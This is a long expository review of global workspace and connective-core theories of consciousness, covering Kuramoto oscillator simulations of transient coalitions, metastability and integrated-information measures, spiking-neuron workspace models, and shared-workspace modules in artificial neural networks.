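Intelligence and consciousness may also occur separately. The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron argued in 2016 that insects have subjective experience, because insect brains combine information about the animal's position, surroundings and needs to choose an action. They see the same arrangement in the evolutionarily ancient parts of vertebrate brains. In *Consciousness as integrated perception, motivation, cognition, and action*, Shanahan (2016) tries to reconcile this view with global workspace theory.

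But automatic behaviour also meets this description, since someone brushing their teeth has to find the toothbrush and pick it up. That person seems to have experienced the scene by Klein and Barron's criterion, but not according to workspace theory. Shanahan rejects the suggestion that the person had a basic awareness without being aware of having it, because the toothbrush's location made no difference to what the experience was like from their own point of view.

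Shanahan's solution is that the same behaviour can be a sign of awareness in one animal and not in another. A person can pick up a toothbrush without using language, working memory or planning, which leaves much of the brain's capacity uninvolved. An animal with fewer resources may use all of them for something similar. In his view, awareness depends on whether the animal integrates the resources it has, however few. He concludes that the theory applies to birds and potentially to insects.

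On this view, a small brain could be conscious without being clever, and a worm with a connective core would be a possible candidate for consciousness rather than a counterexample. Shanahan does not discuss worms in the commentary. His criterion needs a lower limit, because even a device with two parts could integrate everything it has. The behavioural signs he lists might provide that limit. For example, a cat waits beside the hole where a mouse has disappeared, and it weighs food against danger before committing its whole body to one action.

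### A workspace in the first vertebrates

Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, use unlimited associative learning as the marker of minimal consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, connect events separated by a gap in time, revise the value it gives to something, and build new associations on old ones. Jablonka and the neuroscientist Simona Ginsburg, who developed the idea, attribute this ability to vertebrates, some arthropods, and cephalopods such as octopuses and squid. They do not include nematodes, so on this account a rich club alone would not make the worm conscious.

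Early vertebrates had no neocortex, so Zacks and Jablonka propose that their workspace was in the structure from which the mammalian hippocampus evolved. In living fish, the counterpart of this structure combines information from vision, hearing and the lateral line (which detects movement in the water) with smell and signals about the animal's needs. It is also a major route from the outer forebrain to the areas that control movement. Its neurons are highly interconnected, but few are active at a time, which could create the limited capacity that a workspace requires.

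If so, one structure originally served as both memory and workspace. Zacks and Jablonka suggest that the two functions later separated in mammals and birds, with the hippocampus specialising in memory. The pigeon map is compatible with this, since its hippocampal hub lies outside the rich club. However, the human rich club that van den Heuvel and Sporns identified includes the hippocampus.

The evidence for the proposal is mostly anatomical and comes largely from a few well-studied fish, not from the lineages closest to the first vertebrates. Zacks and Jablonka know of no study that has looked for ignition in fish or amphibians, but they predict it will occur in these animals, especially when an animal has to learn something complex or make a difficult decision.

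## Oscillator simulations of transient coalitions

A wiring map shows which brain regions can affect one another, but not whether they form coalitions or how long those coalitions last. Shanahan studied this by simulating a network whose parts only oscillate. He assumed that regions with synchronised rhythms are working together, and so treated synchrony as a sign of a coalition. Coalitions kept forming and breaking up, even though the network had no hubs.

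### Phase, coupling and synchrony

The simulation uses a model that the Japanese physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto devised. Each oscillator is like the hand of a clock, and its only property is its phase, θ, the angle it has reached in its cycle. Left alone, it turns at a steady rate, ω. Coupling makes it speed up or slow down depending on the phases of the others. If N oscillators all affect one another with strength K, then

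rate of change of θ(i) = ω + (K / N) × the sum of sin(θ(j) − θ(i) − α) over all j.

When the phase lag, α, is zero, an oscillator slightly behind another speeds up and one slightly ahead slows down, so their phases draw together. With a positive lag, each oscillator tends to move a little behind the others. They can't all be behind one another, so the lag weakens the pull towards synchrony. The lag is a simple stand-in for the time signals take to travel.

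The effect is easy to calculate for two identical oscillators. If each affects the other with strength k, the gap between their phases, δ, changes at the rate −2k × cos(α) × sin(δ). The pull is strongest when α is zero and vanishes when α is π/2, a quarter of a cycle. Beyond that, the oscillators push each other's phases apart.

The order parameter, R, measures how synchronised a group is. Mark each oscillator's phase as a point on the rim of a circle of radius 1, find the average position of the points, and measure its distance from the centre:

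R = |average of e^(iθ)|.

R is 1 if all the phases are equal, 0 for two oscillators half a cycle apart, and 0.71 for two a quarter of a cycle apart. Unrelated oscillators rarely cancel out exactly, and *Emergence of metastability in frustrated oscillatory networks* (2024) gives 1/√N as the typical R for a group of N, which is about 0.18 for a group of 32.

Researchers long expected that identical oscillators with identical coupling would either synchronise or drift indefinitely. In 2002, Kuramoto and Dorjsuren Battogtokh found that some could synchronise while others exactly like them did not (Panaggio and Abrams, *Chimera states*, 2014). Strogatz named this a chimera state, after the mythical beast made of parts of different animals. In 2008 he, Daniel Abrams and two colleagues produced one in a network of just two groups, with stronger coupling inside each group than between them. Shanahan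 saw such states as a model of competition, in which some members of a population form an alliance and exclude the rest.

### Eight communities of oscillators

*Metastable Chimera States in Community-Structured Oscillator Networks* (Shanahan, 2009; published in *Chaos* in 2010) extended the two-group network to eight communities of 32 oscillators. Each oscillator is linked to the 31 others in its community with strength 0.6, and to 32 chosen at random from the 224 in other communities with strength 0.4. Its links within the community therefore have a total strength of 31 × 0.6 = 18.6, and its links to other communities a total of 32 × 0.4 = 12.8.

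All the oscillators have the same natural frequency and the simulation contains no noise, so any change in which oscillators synchronise with each other must come from the network's own dynamics. Shanahan varied only the phase lag, which he expressed as β = π/2 − α. Two oscillators would exert no pull on each other at β = 0, and exert about a tenth of the full pull at β = 0.1.

He calculated the order parameter separately for each community, c, at each moment, t, and called it φ(c, t). Three measures summarise how it behaves:

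- The metastability index, λ, is the variance of φ(c, t) over time, averaged over the communities. It is high if communities move in and out of synchrony.
- The chimera index, χ, is the variance of φ(c, t) across the communities at one moment, averaged over time. It is high if some communities are synchronised while others are not.
- Coalition entropy, H, measures how varied the set of synchronised communities is. A community counts as synchronised if φ(c, t) is above 0.8.

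With M communities there are 2^M possible coalitions, including the empty one. If p(s) is the fraction of time for which coalition s occurs, then

H = −(1 / M) × the sum of p(s) × log₂ p(s) over all coalitions s.

H is 0 if the same coalition is always present and 1 if every possible coalition occurs equally often.

Coalition entropy captures something the other two measures miss. Suppose each of four communities, A to D, is either fully synchronised (φ = 1) or not synchronised at all (φ = 0) at any moment. The table compares two sequences of six moments.

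| Moment | Synchronised in the repetitive sequence | Synchronised in the varied sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | C, D | C, D |
| 3 | A, B | A, C |
| 4 | C, D | B, D |
| 5 | A, B | A, D |
| 6 | C, D | B, C |
| **Metastability index** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Chimera index** | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Coalition entropy** | 0.25 | 0.65 |

In both sequences, every community is synchronised half the time and two communities are synchronised at each moment, so λ and χ are the same. But the repetitive sequence has only two coalitions, each with probability 1/2, which gives H = 1/4. The varied sequence has six, which gives H = log₂(6)/4 = 0.65.

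Real values of λ and χ are lower than these because synchrony in the simulation changes gradually. Shanahan takes 0.083 as the practical maximum for λ, the value for a community that spends equal time at every level of synchrony. His practical maximum for χ is 0.143, the value for a system that spends half its time in a perfect chimera state.

### Between order and disorder

Shanahan ran 500 trials with β chosen at random between 0 and π/4 (about 0.79). The metastability and chimera indices were highest when β was between 0.05 and 0.15, and coalition entropy was highest between 0.1 and 0.2. Near β = 0, the oscillators hardly synchronised. Above about 0.39, all the communities tended towards full synchrony, and all three measures fell.

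Varied coalitions require a regime between disorder and order. No community stays synchronised long enough to join a coalition in the disordered regime, and all communities belong to the same coalition in the ordered regime.

In a typical run with β near 0.1, λ was 0.054 and χ was 0.053, about 65 and 37 per cent of their practical maximums. Coalition entropy was 0.63, about what it would be if 34 of the 256 possible coalitions occurred equally often and the rest never occurred. At one point, one community was synchronized with five others but not with the remaining two. Thirty time steps later, three of the five had dropped out and those two had joined.

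To follow that change, Shanahan also measured whether two communities were in phase with each other. Coalition entropy does not take phase differences between communities into account, so two communities that are each perfectly synchronised but half a cycle apart count as members of the same coalition, although on Fries's account they would communicate poorly. The entropy therefore measures the variety of internally synchronised communities, which is not quite the variety of coalitions.

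The model also does not explain what breaks a coalition up. Shanahan observed that attraction and repulsion alternate within each community in the critical region, but he could not explain why. In *Metastability induced by non-reciprocal adaptive couplings in Kuramoto models*, Nag Chowdhury and Meyer-Ortmanns (2025) studied a related noise-free model whose couplings change over time, and traced its sudden changes to individual oscillators that move from one synchronised cluster to another. The same mechanism may operate in Shanahan's network, but whether it does is unknown.

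The states in his network are also less strictly divided than the original chimeras, in which one group stayed synchronised and the other did not. *The changing notion of chimera states, a critical review* (Haugland, 2021) describes how researchers have stretched the term to cover many other mixtures of synchrony and disorder. Shanahan's communities take turns synchronising, often only partly, so "chimera-like", which he also uses, is the safer description.

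### The link to integrated information

A high coalition entropy can also arise by chance. If two communities switched on and off at random, with no effect on each other, all four coalitions would be equally common and H would be 1. In *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity* (2021), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, including Shanahan, applied a measure that would be zero in this case.

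The measure comes from integrated information theory, Tononi's theory of consciousness. It compares how well a whole system's present state predicts its future with how well its parts predict their own futures separately. For a system divided into two parts,

φ = I(whole) − I(part 1) − I(part 2),

where I is the mutual information between the state at one time and the state a fixed delay later, in bits. (This φ is unrelated to the φ(c, t) above.) The researcher calculates φ for every way of dividing the system in two, of which there are 127 for eight communities, and uses the division across which the least information is lost, after correcting for unequal parts.

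Here are three examples with two communities that can each be on or off. In the first two, all four starting states are equally likely. In the third, the communities start either both on or both off, with equal probability.

| What happens next | I(whole) | I(part 1) + I(part 2) | φ | Revised φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each community keeps its own state | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The communities swap states | 2 | 0 + 0 | 2 | 2 |
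| Both keep the state they share | 1 | 1 + 1 | −1 | 0 |

When the communities swap states, neither community's present state predicts its own future, but their joint state fully predicts the future of both. The value in the last row is negative because both parts contain the same bit, so the formula subtracts it twice. Mediano and colleagues therefore used a revised measure, Φᴿ, that adds this redundancy back.

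They ran 1,500 simulations of a network almost identical to Shanahan's and recorded which communities were synchronised. Φᴿ was zero when the oscillators were desynchronised and peaked at the same phase lag as coalition entropy, but its peak was much narrower. So communities can move in and out of synchrony in many combinations without integrating much information. Φᴿ also grew as the delay increased from short to longer, even though the whole system became less predictable. Over short delays, most of the information about the future was available from the communities separately.

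Mediano and colleagues explicitly set aside the theory's claims about consciousness, and they used its 2008 version, which later versions have replaced. Their result links two ways of measuring complexity in a simulation but doesn't show that the simulation has anything to do with experience. The peak also occurs in a network without a core. Measuring Φᴿ in a real brain would be hard, because recording 5 per cent of the on/off states incorrectly could reduce the measured value by 70 per cent.

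### Does variance measure metastability?

Researchers disagree about what metastability means. Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability*, propose a broad definition in which a pattern of activity is metastable if it is long-lived but transient. Hancock, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Metastability demystified*, propose a stricter one that requires the system's dynamics to contain saddles, which are states that attract activity from some directions and repel it in others.

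A ball in a landscape with two valleys settles permanently in one of them if nothing disturbs it. If random kicks keep striking it, it stays in one valley for a long time until a run of kicks happens to carry it over the hill. Rossi and colleagues call this metastable. Hancock and colleagues call it multistable, because each valley is a stable resting place that the ball leaves only when noise pushes it out. In a metastable system, by their definition, the ball approaches something more like a mountain pass, slows down there and rolls off the other side without a kick.

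Shanahan's simulation has no noise, so noise cannot explain why its coalitions change. But Hancock and colleagues know of no formal investigation of whether it contains saddles. The broader definition fits it more easily, provided that its coalitions count as long-lived. The connective core hypothesis does not depend on whether the simulation contains saddles, since Shanahan expected both internal dynamics and outside events to break up coalitions.

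The metastability index cannot establish that a system is metastable under either definition. A community whose synchrony runs 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 has the same variance as one that runs 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, although only the first stays in each state for several steps. Variance ignores the order of the values, so it cannot measure how long a state lasts. Hancock and colleagues add that metastable dynamics, multistable dynamics and random fluctuations can all produce a high variance. They recommend treating the index as a signature of metastability, not a test for it.

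Later studies have also changed what the index measures. Shanahan calculated the variance in synchrony within each community and averaged the results, but studies of brain scans usually measure how much synchrony across the whole brain varies. The two methods can give opposite results. If two communities are each perfectly synchronised but drift past one another, Shanahan's index is 0, while synchrony across the whole network swings between 0 and 1. *Emergence of metastability in frustrated oscillatory networks* avoids this confusion by calculating the index at each of three levels, from small blocks of oscillators to the entire network.

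The index may still be useful for comparing groups of people, but the results are mixed. Hancock and colleagues review two studies that found lower values in people with Alzheimer's disease than in healthier participants. Their results conflict on whether people with milder impairment have higher or lower values than those with Alzheimer's. Studies of schizophrenia have found higher values in patients than in healthy people, so more variation isn't always better.

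### What hubs change

In his 2012 paper, Shanahan identifies the lack of a connective core as the main limitation of the oscillator model, whose network is modular and small-world. Every oscillator has 63 links, so none is a hub by degree. The coalitions also do not compete for a shared channel of limited capacity. The model therefore supports the idea that modular networks can produce temporary coalitions, but it does not test whether a core helps them form or limits them to one at a time.

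Panaggio and Abrams describe simulations of networks in which a few nodes, the hubs, have very many links. The hubs were more likely to synchronise than the other oscillators. In random networks without such hubs, all the oscillators seemed equally likely to synchronise.

Gollo, Zalesky and colleagues (2015), in *Dwelling Quietly in the Rich Club*, studied hubs in a real wiring map, the macaque network that Harriger and colleagues analysed. They gave every region the same equations, so differences in behaviour could only come from the wiring. Each simulated region had a slow rhythm of about 8 cycles per second with a fast one of about 110 on top, so about 14 fast peaks fitted into each slow cycle. The regions synchronised their fast peaks but not always their slow ones, so they split into 14 groups according to when their slow peaks occurred.

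Regions often switched between these groups, but hubs did so less. The time between a rich-club region's slow peaks differed from the network average by 3.9 milliseconds, compared with 6.3 milliseconds for peripheral regions. One prefrontal hub could stay in the same group for several seconds, and its longest stays were almost ten times as long as those of a peripheral visual region. Hubs also helped the regions connected to them synchronise with one another.

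Regions differed in stability mainly because they had different numbers of incoming links. When Gollo and colleagues rewired the network but kept each region's number of links, stability still varied about as much between regions. It varied less in random networks, where regions had more similar numbers of links. A hub's stability therefore doesn't depend mainly on unusually dense connections to other hubs. A region with many inputs responds to their combined activity, which varies less than the activity of any single input. Gollo and colleagues suggest that hubs may be "slaves" to the rhythm of the whole network.

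This result is ambiguous for Shanahan's theory. A core that changes more slowly than the regions around it could hold a pattern long enough for other processes to respond. In the simulation, links from the core to the periphery also stabilised the activity of the regions they joined more than links from the periphery to the core did, which suggests that hubs have some influence of their own. But winner-takes-all competition requires a hub to favour one coalition over the rest, and a hub that follows the average of its inputs may not do so. The simulation had no stimuli or tasks, so it could not test this.

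Other simulations suggest that hubs help connect modules. *Kuramoto model simulation of neural hubs and dynamic synchrony* reports a critical regime in both human and macaque networks, between a state in which modules synchronise separately and one in which the whole network synchronises. In the macaque network, the 15 regions with the most links took part in all the functional modules.

Removing hubs has had different effects in different models. Hancock and colleagues describe a simulation based on the wiring of the human brain in which removing connector hubs made brain-wide synchrony more variable. *The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics* reports that, in a simulation of individual neurons in a small piece of cortex, removing 7,993 hub neurons eliminated the network's synchronous bursts, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not change them.

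These results need not conflict. Variability is highest near the transition between order and disorder, so the effect of a lesion depends on where the network starts. If hubs hold a network close to full synchrony, removing some may bring it nearer the transition and increase variability. If the network is already near the transition, the same lesion may push it into disorder. This would also explain why severe damage has a simpler effect. In *Brain architecture-based vulnerability to traumatic injury*, whole-brain Kuramoto models barely synchronised once lesions had cut off 75 per cent of the regions. A rise or fall in variability after a lesion is therefore not enough to show what hubs contribute to coalitions.

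### Fitting the models to brain scans

Researchers apply an oscillator model to a real brain by replacing the artificial communities with a map of the brain's wiring. Each region becomes an oscillator or a group of them, the map sets the strength of the coupling, and the distances between regions can set the delays. They convert the simulated activity into the signal that fMRI would record and compare its functional connectivity with that of real scans. For a map of 66 regions, this means comparing 2,145 correlations. They adjust settings such as the overall strength of coupling to make the match as close as possible.

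According to Shanahan's 2012 paper, Joana Cabral and colleagues showed in 2011 that a model similar to his could reproduce fMRI data from people at rest. The simulated patterns included the default mode network, which contains prominent parts of the human connective core he proposed. Shanahan, Hellyer and other colleagues at Imperial College later used such models, including in a 2014 study of attention. In his retrospective, Shanahan says the model predicts fMRI data well under various experimental conditions, but only in the metastable regime.

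That restriction makes the fit more informative, because the wiring is the same at every setting and so cannot alone explain why one setting works better than another. But much of the match may come from the wiring, which already accounted for most of the variation in functional connectivity in Hagmann and colleagues' data. Any model in which connected regions tend to be active together would therefore match the data to some extent.

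A good fit also doesn't identify the mechanism, because models with different dynamics can fit the same kind of data. Hancock and colleagues describe a whole-brain model of spiking neurons, also based on human wiring, in which noise moves activity between several patterns. As the coupling between regions increases, the number of stable states rises from one to five, and near that transition the activity resembles resting fMRI. This model is multistable by their definition, so the scans it reproduces cannot by themselves show that the brain is metastable.

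Averaging correlations over a whole scan can hide transient coalitions. Suppose one pair of regions has a correlation of 0.5 throughout a scan, while another pair's correlation alternates between 1 and 0, spending equal time at each. Both average 0.5, but only the second pair joins and leaves a coalition. A model can therefore match all the average correlations and still get the sequence of coalitions wrong.

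How long each pattern lasts might be more revealing. If random noise ends each pattern, the durations should usually follow an exponential distribution, in which short durations are the most common and longer ones are steadily rarer. Hancock and colleagues note that some metastable simulations instead produce a gamma distribution, which can peak at an intermediate duration. But Rossi and colleagues show that chaotic systems without noise can also produce exponential durations, so finding them in brain recordings would not prove that noise ends the patterns.

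Hancock and colleagues also suggest building two realistic models, one metastable and one multistable, and testing which better fits the recordings. Researchers could test the connective core in the same way, by comparing a network that has a core with one that has the same modules and number of links but no hubs. They could then see which better reproduces the order and duration of coalitions, as well as the average correlations.

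## Working models of broadcast through fixed hubs or flexible routing

Shanahan's oscillators form coalitions but have no shared channel to compete for. Other models include one, and they differ in what carries the signals. In a fixed-hub model, the same small set of units carries all long-range traffic, whatever its content. In a routing model, the wiring offers many possible paths, and the content or task determines which are effective. The workspace then consists of whichever units are currently coupled, and these may change within a second.

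*Routing in the brain* (Graham, 2014) distinguishes topology (the pattern of connections) from routing (the control of which paths signals take). By then, researchers had learned a good deal about the brain's topology but had done very little work on its routing.

Shanahan's theory combines fixed hubs with flexible routing, because the core's wiring is fixed while the coalitions that couple through it change. He contrasts the brain with the Internet, where parts of one message can travel by different routes, so the cables reveal little about the traffic. One brain region can directly influence another only if a pathway joins them, so he treats the wiring as good evidence of how influence flows. But a pathway only makes influence possible, so something else must determine which processes couple through the core at a given moment. Shanahan thinks synchronised rhythms probably play a part.

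### A robot that rehearses its moves

In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, Shanahan (2006) built a workspace into the controller of a simulated robot. The robot faced a version of a problem Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman set for rats in 1949. The rats found rewards in both the dark and light arms of a T-shaped maze, and later received a shock in a dark room elsewhere. Back in the maze, they preferred the light arm. They could see neither arm when they chose, so they seemed to anticipate what they would find.

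The robot stands among a green, a red and a blue cylinder, and its camera shows only the one straight ahead. When it sees green, its strongest tendency is to turn right, which would bring the red cylinder into view. It has learned to associate red with punishment and the blue cylinder, on its left, with reward.

Three motor areas can generate candidate actions, each with a certain strength. A component modelled on the basal ganglia selects the strongest action but holds it back until its strength passes a threshold. Meanwhile, the camera image enters the workspace, which broadcasts it to three association areas. Each area can produce an image of the predicted result of one action, and these images compete to enter the workspace next. A component modelled on the amygdala responds to the winning image by strengthening or weakening the selected action.

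| Cycle | What happens in a typical run |
|---|---|
| 0 | The green cylinder comes into view |
| 4 | Turning right is the strongest recommendation, but the controller holds it back |
| 7–8 | The workspace broadcasts the green image, and the expected red image replaces it |
| 11–13 | Punishment neurons weaken turning right, so turning left becomes the candidate |
| 16–20 | The workspace broadcasts green again, and the expected blue image replaces it |
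| 22–23 | Reward neurons have strengthened turning left, and the robot turns left |

In runs without camera input, the controller alternated between stable periods and abrupt changes. Shanahan found that the mutual information between the workspace and each association area peaked in the stable periods, when the area settled into a pattern similar to the one in the workspace. An area with no similar pattern in its repertoire became inactive. Broadcast in this model therefore means copying an image, which is narrower than the spread of influence that Shanahan later described.

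The robot shows that areas working in parallel can produce a series of single states, and that a controller can use this series to override a habit. It doesn't show that broadcast is necessary, because an ordinary program could have tried the two actions in turn. A training script had also supplied every association the robot needed, so it never had to combine skills in a new way. Shanahan notes that the controller also could not represent an uncertain situation such as "red or blue", ignored large parts of the space of possible plans, and could backtrack only crudely.

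### A workspace of spiking neurons

The robot's artificial neurons were lookup tables, but Shanahan's *A Spiking Neuron Model of Cortical Broadcast and Competition* (2008) used more realistic neurons that fire in brief spikes. The model's workspace had five interconnected areas of 256 neurons each. A pattern that reached one area spread to the others and back, so it could reverberate after its source had stopped. Populations outside the workspace inhibited one another as they competed to place patterns in it, and feedback from the workspace amplified their activity.

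The model produced a series of broadcast states in 36 trials, but it had two faults, which Shanahan (2007) describes in a *Supplementary Note*. Patterns tended to fade before a new one arrived, and whenever two patterns competed, the loser later took over the workspace. In 36 further trials, he strengthened the excitation and inhibition. Patterns then lasted until a new one displaced them, and in several trials the winner completely excluded the other pattern. The wiring was the same in both sets, so exclusion depended on the balance of excitation and inhibition as well as on the bottleneck.

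Connor and Shanahan (2010), in *A computational model of a global neuronal workspace with stochastic connections*, examined this balance in a simpler workspace of 1,280 excitatory and 320 inhibitory neurons. They arranged the excitatory neurons on a ring and linked them at random into about 256 closed loops of around five neurons. Consecutive neurons in a loop were at least 192 places apart, so every loop had members in different parts of the ring, close to different specialists. Each excitatory neuron belonged to only one loop and stimulated only one other excitatory neuron in the workspace. The inhibitory neurons responded to total activity and suppressed neurons at random. A pattern consisted of activity in 37 particular loops.

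Connor and Shanahan sent the workspace a single pulse of one pattern, then a pulse of a different pattern at least 100 milliseconds later. A few hundred milliseconds after the second pulse, the two patterns often shared the activity about equally. Stronger inhibition sometimes let one pattern dominate briefly, but it also kept both from reverberating for long. With identical settings, the second pattern prevailed in one trial, and the first almost completely blocked it in another.

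The result changed when the input lasted longer. When pulses arrived every 10 milliseconds for 160 milliseconds, the second pattern consistently won. Each pattern kept about three-quarters of its loops active while its own input continued. But the first pattern's input had stopped by the time the second pattern's input arrived, so the first pattern's activity was already fading when the two competed.

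The full model added three specialists of 2,048 neurons each. Connor and Shanahan trained one to respond to pattern A with pattern B, another to respond to B with C, and the third to respond to B with D. When they put A into the workspace, B followed, and then C and D competed. Usually one took over, though traces of the other remained. The specialists that produced C and D also inhibited each other directly, so the outcome did not depend on the workspace alone.

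In this model, limited capacity alone often led to sharing, whereas Shanahan assumes that coalitions can't share the core. A clear winner emerged only with sustained input or additional inhibition. The model also doesn't include the formation of new coalitions. Its loops have no excitatory links with one another, which keeps each pattern intact but prevents the workspace from combining patterns.

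In *Modeling the Neural Basis of Cognitive Integration and Consciousness*, Shanahan and Connor argue that a workspace would probably emerge in the kind of small-world network that evolution seems to favour. Their spiking models don't test this, because the workspace is built into them.

### Opening a route by timing

Fries's hypothesis of communication through coherence explains how routes could change while the wiring stays the same. Coherence is a consistent relationship between the phases of two neuron groups' rhythms. According to *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (2026), this lets one group's signals repeatedly arrive when the other group is highly excitable.

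Suppose the receiving group has 50 cycles per second, so each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, and groups A and B both connect to it with strength w. As a simple illustration, let the effect of a signal be

w × (1 + cos Δ) / 2,

where Δ is the angle by which the signal misses the moment of greatest excitability. If A's signals arrive exactly at that moment, their effect is w. If B's arrive 10 milliseconds later, which is half a cycle, their effect is zero. Shifting the receiving group's rhythm by 10 milliseconds closes the route from A and opens the one from B, though no connection has changed.

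Wildie and Shanahan (2012), in *Establishing communication between neuronal populations through competitive entrainment*, simulated two groups of neurons, each driven by its own stimulus, competing to synchronize a third group with their own gamma rhythm (some tens of cycles per second). The third group tended to synchronize with the group driven by the more coherent stimulus, and then passed on that stimulus. When the two stimuli were equally coherent, the third group's output alternated between them, much as perception does in binocular rivalry.

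The alternation shows that one set of connections can carry different contents at different times without anything outside the groups controlling the switch. But it is only weak evidence that the brain does this, because models based on mutual inhibition and fatigue also alternate. The simulation had a single receiving group and no hub network, so it modelled competition for a route but not the broadcast that should follow.

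Coherence doesn't always restrict a route to one content. McLelland and VanRullen (2016), in *Theta-Gamma Coding Meets Communication-through-Coherence*, compared Fries's hypothesis with a scheme that represents several items in sequence, one per gamma cycle. Their simulated network switched between the two when the strength of inhibition changed.

It is also difficult to show that coherence causes communication. If A strongly drives another group, that group's activity tends to follow A's rhythm, so coherence could result from communication. Strong signals may not need coherence. Hahn (2019) proposes that they can pass in a single burst, while weaker ones depend on a rhythm that builds up slowly.

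The hypothesis also does not specify what adjusts the rhythms. In *Top down control of cortical gamma band communication*, Quax, Jensen and Tiesinga model a case in which the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, shifts the slower alpha rhythm of two cortical areas and so changes the gamma coherence between them. The pulvinar would then be a fixed controller of flexible routes, and signals would not have to pass through it. In 2006, Shanahan had instead considered the pulvinar as a relay that carries signals between cortical areas. He left open whether the workspace consisted of fibres from the thalamus, long-range fibres within the cortex, or both.

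### The brain's router

People are slow at doing two things in quick succession, even if one task involves a sound and the other a picture. Psychologists explain this delay, the psychological refractory period, by dividing each task into perception, decision and movement. Perception and movement can overlap with other tasks, but people can make only one decision at a time.

Suppose these stages take 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds, and the second stimulus appears 100 milliseconds after the first. The first decision lasts from 100 to 300 milliseconds. The brain has finished perceiving the second stimulus by 200, but the second decision can't begin until 300. The second response therefore comes at 600 milliseconds, 500 after its stimulus instead of the usual 400.

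Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, built a network of spiking neurons to explain where the waiting occurs. A router connects two sensory pathways to the possible responses, with a separate group of neurons for each stimulus-response pair. Task-setting neurons, which store the instructions, excite only the groups that the current task requires. A group that receives this excitation accumulates sensory evidence until it reaches a threshold and triggers the response. Without the excitation, even a strong sensory signal has no effect on movement.

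When two stimuli arrive close together, both activate their sensory pathways almost normally. But the task-setting neurons for the first task suppress those for the second, so the second task's router groups can't accumulate evidence yet. Activity near the end of the second sensory pathway keeps information about the second stimulus available. After the first response, inhibition resets the task-setting network and the second decision begins. Zylberberg and colleagues report that the model reproduces the average human response times and their distribution.

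The delay in the simulated router therefore comes from competition over which routes to open, even though each route has its own groups. Shanahan instead argues from a shortage of shared capacity. Observing a serial bottleneck in behaviour is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The router also doesn't solve Shanahan's wiring problem. With 100 stimuli and 100 responses, it would need 10,000 groups of neurons, one for each combination. Zylberberg and colleagues simulated only a few, and say a fully flexible version would need heavily overlapping groups. Instructions open and close the model's paths, so it behaves as a router, but all the paths run through one fixed structure.

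### Competing for slots in an artificial network

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built the same combination directly into several kinds of artificial network, including transformers, the design behind most large language models. A transformer divides its input into a series of positions, such as words or patches of an image. Normally, each position can gather information from every other through attention, which weights each source by how relevant it appears. Goyal and colleagues treated each position as a specialist and replaced these direct exchanges with a small shared memory, divided into slots.

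Each round has three steps:

- **Write.** Every slot produces a query, a list of numbers that depends on what it already holds. Every specialist produces a key, which the network compares with the query, and a value, the information it offers. The better the match between key and query, the more of the specialist's value enters the slot.
- **Read.** All the specialists send queries to the updated slots and add what they receive to their own states. For specialist k, new state = old state + the sum of s(k, j) × v(j) over all slots j, where v(j) is the value from slot j and s(k, j) is its weight.
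- **Update.** Each specialist processes its new state separately, and the next round begins.

The competition in the write step can be soft or hard. Suppose three specialists match a slot with scores of 2, 1 and 0. In the soft version, the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, here 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so all three specialists contribute. In the hard version, only the k specialists with the highest scores may write. With k = 2, the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

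Sharing a few slots also saves computation. With 100 specialists, direct attention takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons. With 8 slots, writing and reading take 800 comparisons each, or 1,600 in total. Shanahan makes a similar argument about saving wiring.

The tests are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were small and the tasks narrow. A transformer with a workspace learned faster than a standard one to recognise equilateral triangles and to answer questions about coloured shapes. The workspace helped only slightly on videos in which the network had to locate an object that others sometimes covered. Accuracy was 70.8 per cent for the standard transformer, 71.3 per cent with soft competition and 71.1 per cent with hard competition. Adding the workspace to a network that learned Atari games raised the median score by 13 per cent on the first game of each pair and 11 per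 cent on the second.

The most informative test varied the number of slots in a network that predicted the movement of bouncing balls. A separation score, with a maximum of 1, measured how well the network distinguished the balls from one another.

| Workspace | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct exchanges) | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.49 | 0.059 |
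| 5 slots | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.35 | 0.080 |

A limited workspace can therefore improve performance as well as save resources, but only within a certain range of sizes, and the best size may differ between tasks. The results give less support to winner-takes-all competition, because several slots can hold different contents at once and soft competition did at least as well as hard competition on the video task.

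The slots stay in place while attention determines which specialists write to them, so the design combines a fixed bottleneck with access that depends on content. It also suggests how processes that lack a common language could communicate. Goyal and colleagues train all the specialists together, which should teach them to write in a form that the others can use. A new combination of specialists benefits only if each of them has already learned this form.

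### A latent workspace for separate networks

Specialists that were not trained together need a way to translate between their internal codes. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) propose one for existing networks that handle, for example, images, language or movement. Each network's code is its latent space, in which similar inputs lie close together. Another network, the global latent workspace, learns to translate between these latent spaces through a shared one.

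Much of the training would need no matched examples. The network translates an item from one code to another and back, and learns to reduce the difference between the result and the original. If f translates from vision to language and g translates back, the error for an image x is the distance between x and g(f(x)). A low error doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because if f turned every cat into "dog" and every dog into "cat", and g reversed the mistake, the error would still be zero. VanRullen and Kanai expect the similar layout of the codes to help align them, and recommend adding matched examples where these exist.

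Access again depends on attention. The current task produces a query, and a module whose key matches it connects to the workspace. A very strong or surprising input has a "master key" that lets it connect whatever the task. The workspace then translates the content into every module's code and places each translation in an internal copy for that module. Only connected modules exchange activity with their copies, so someone who hears the word "tiger" might have a visual translation available without picturing the animal.

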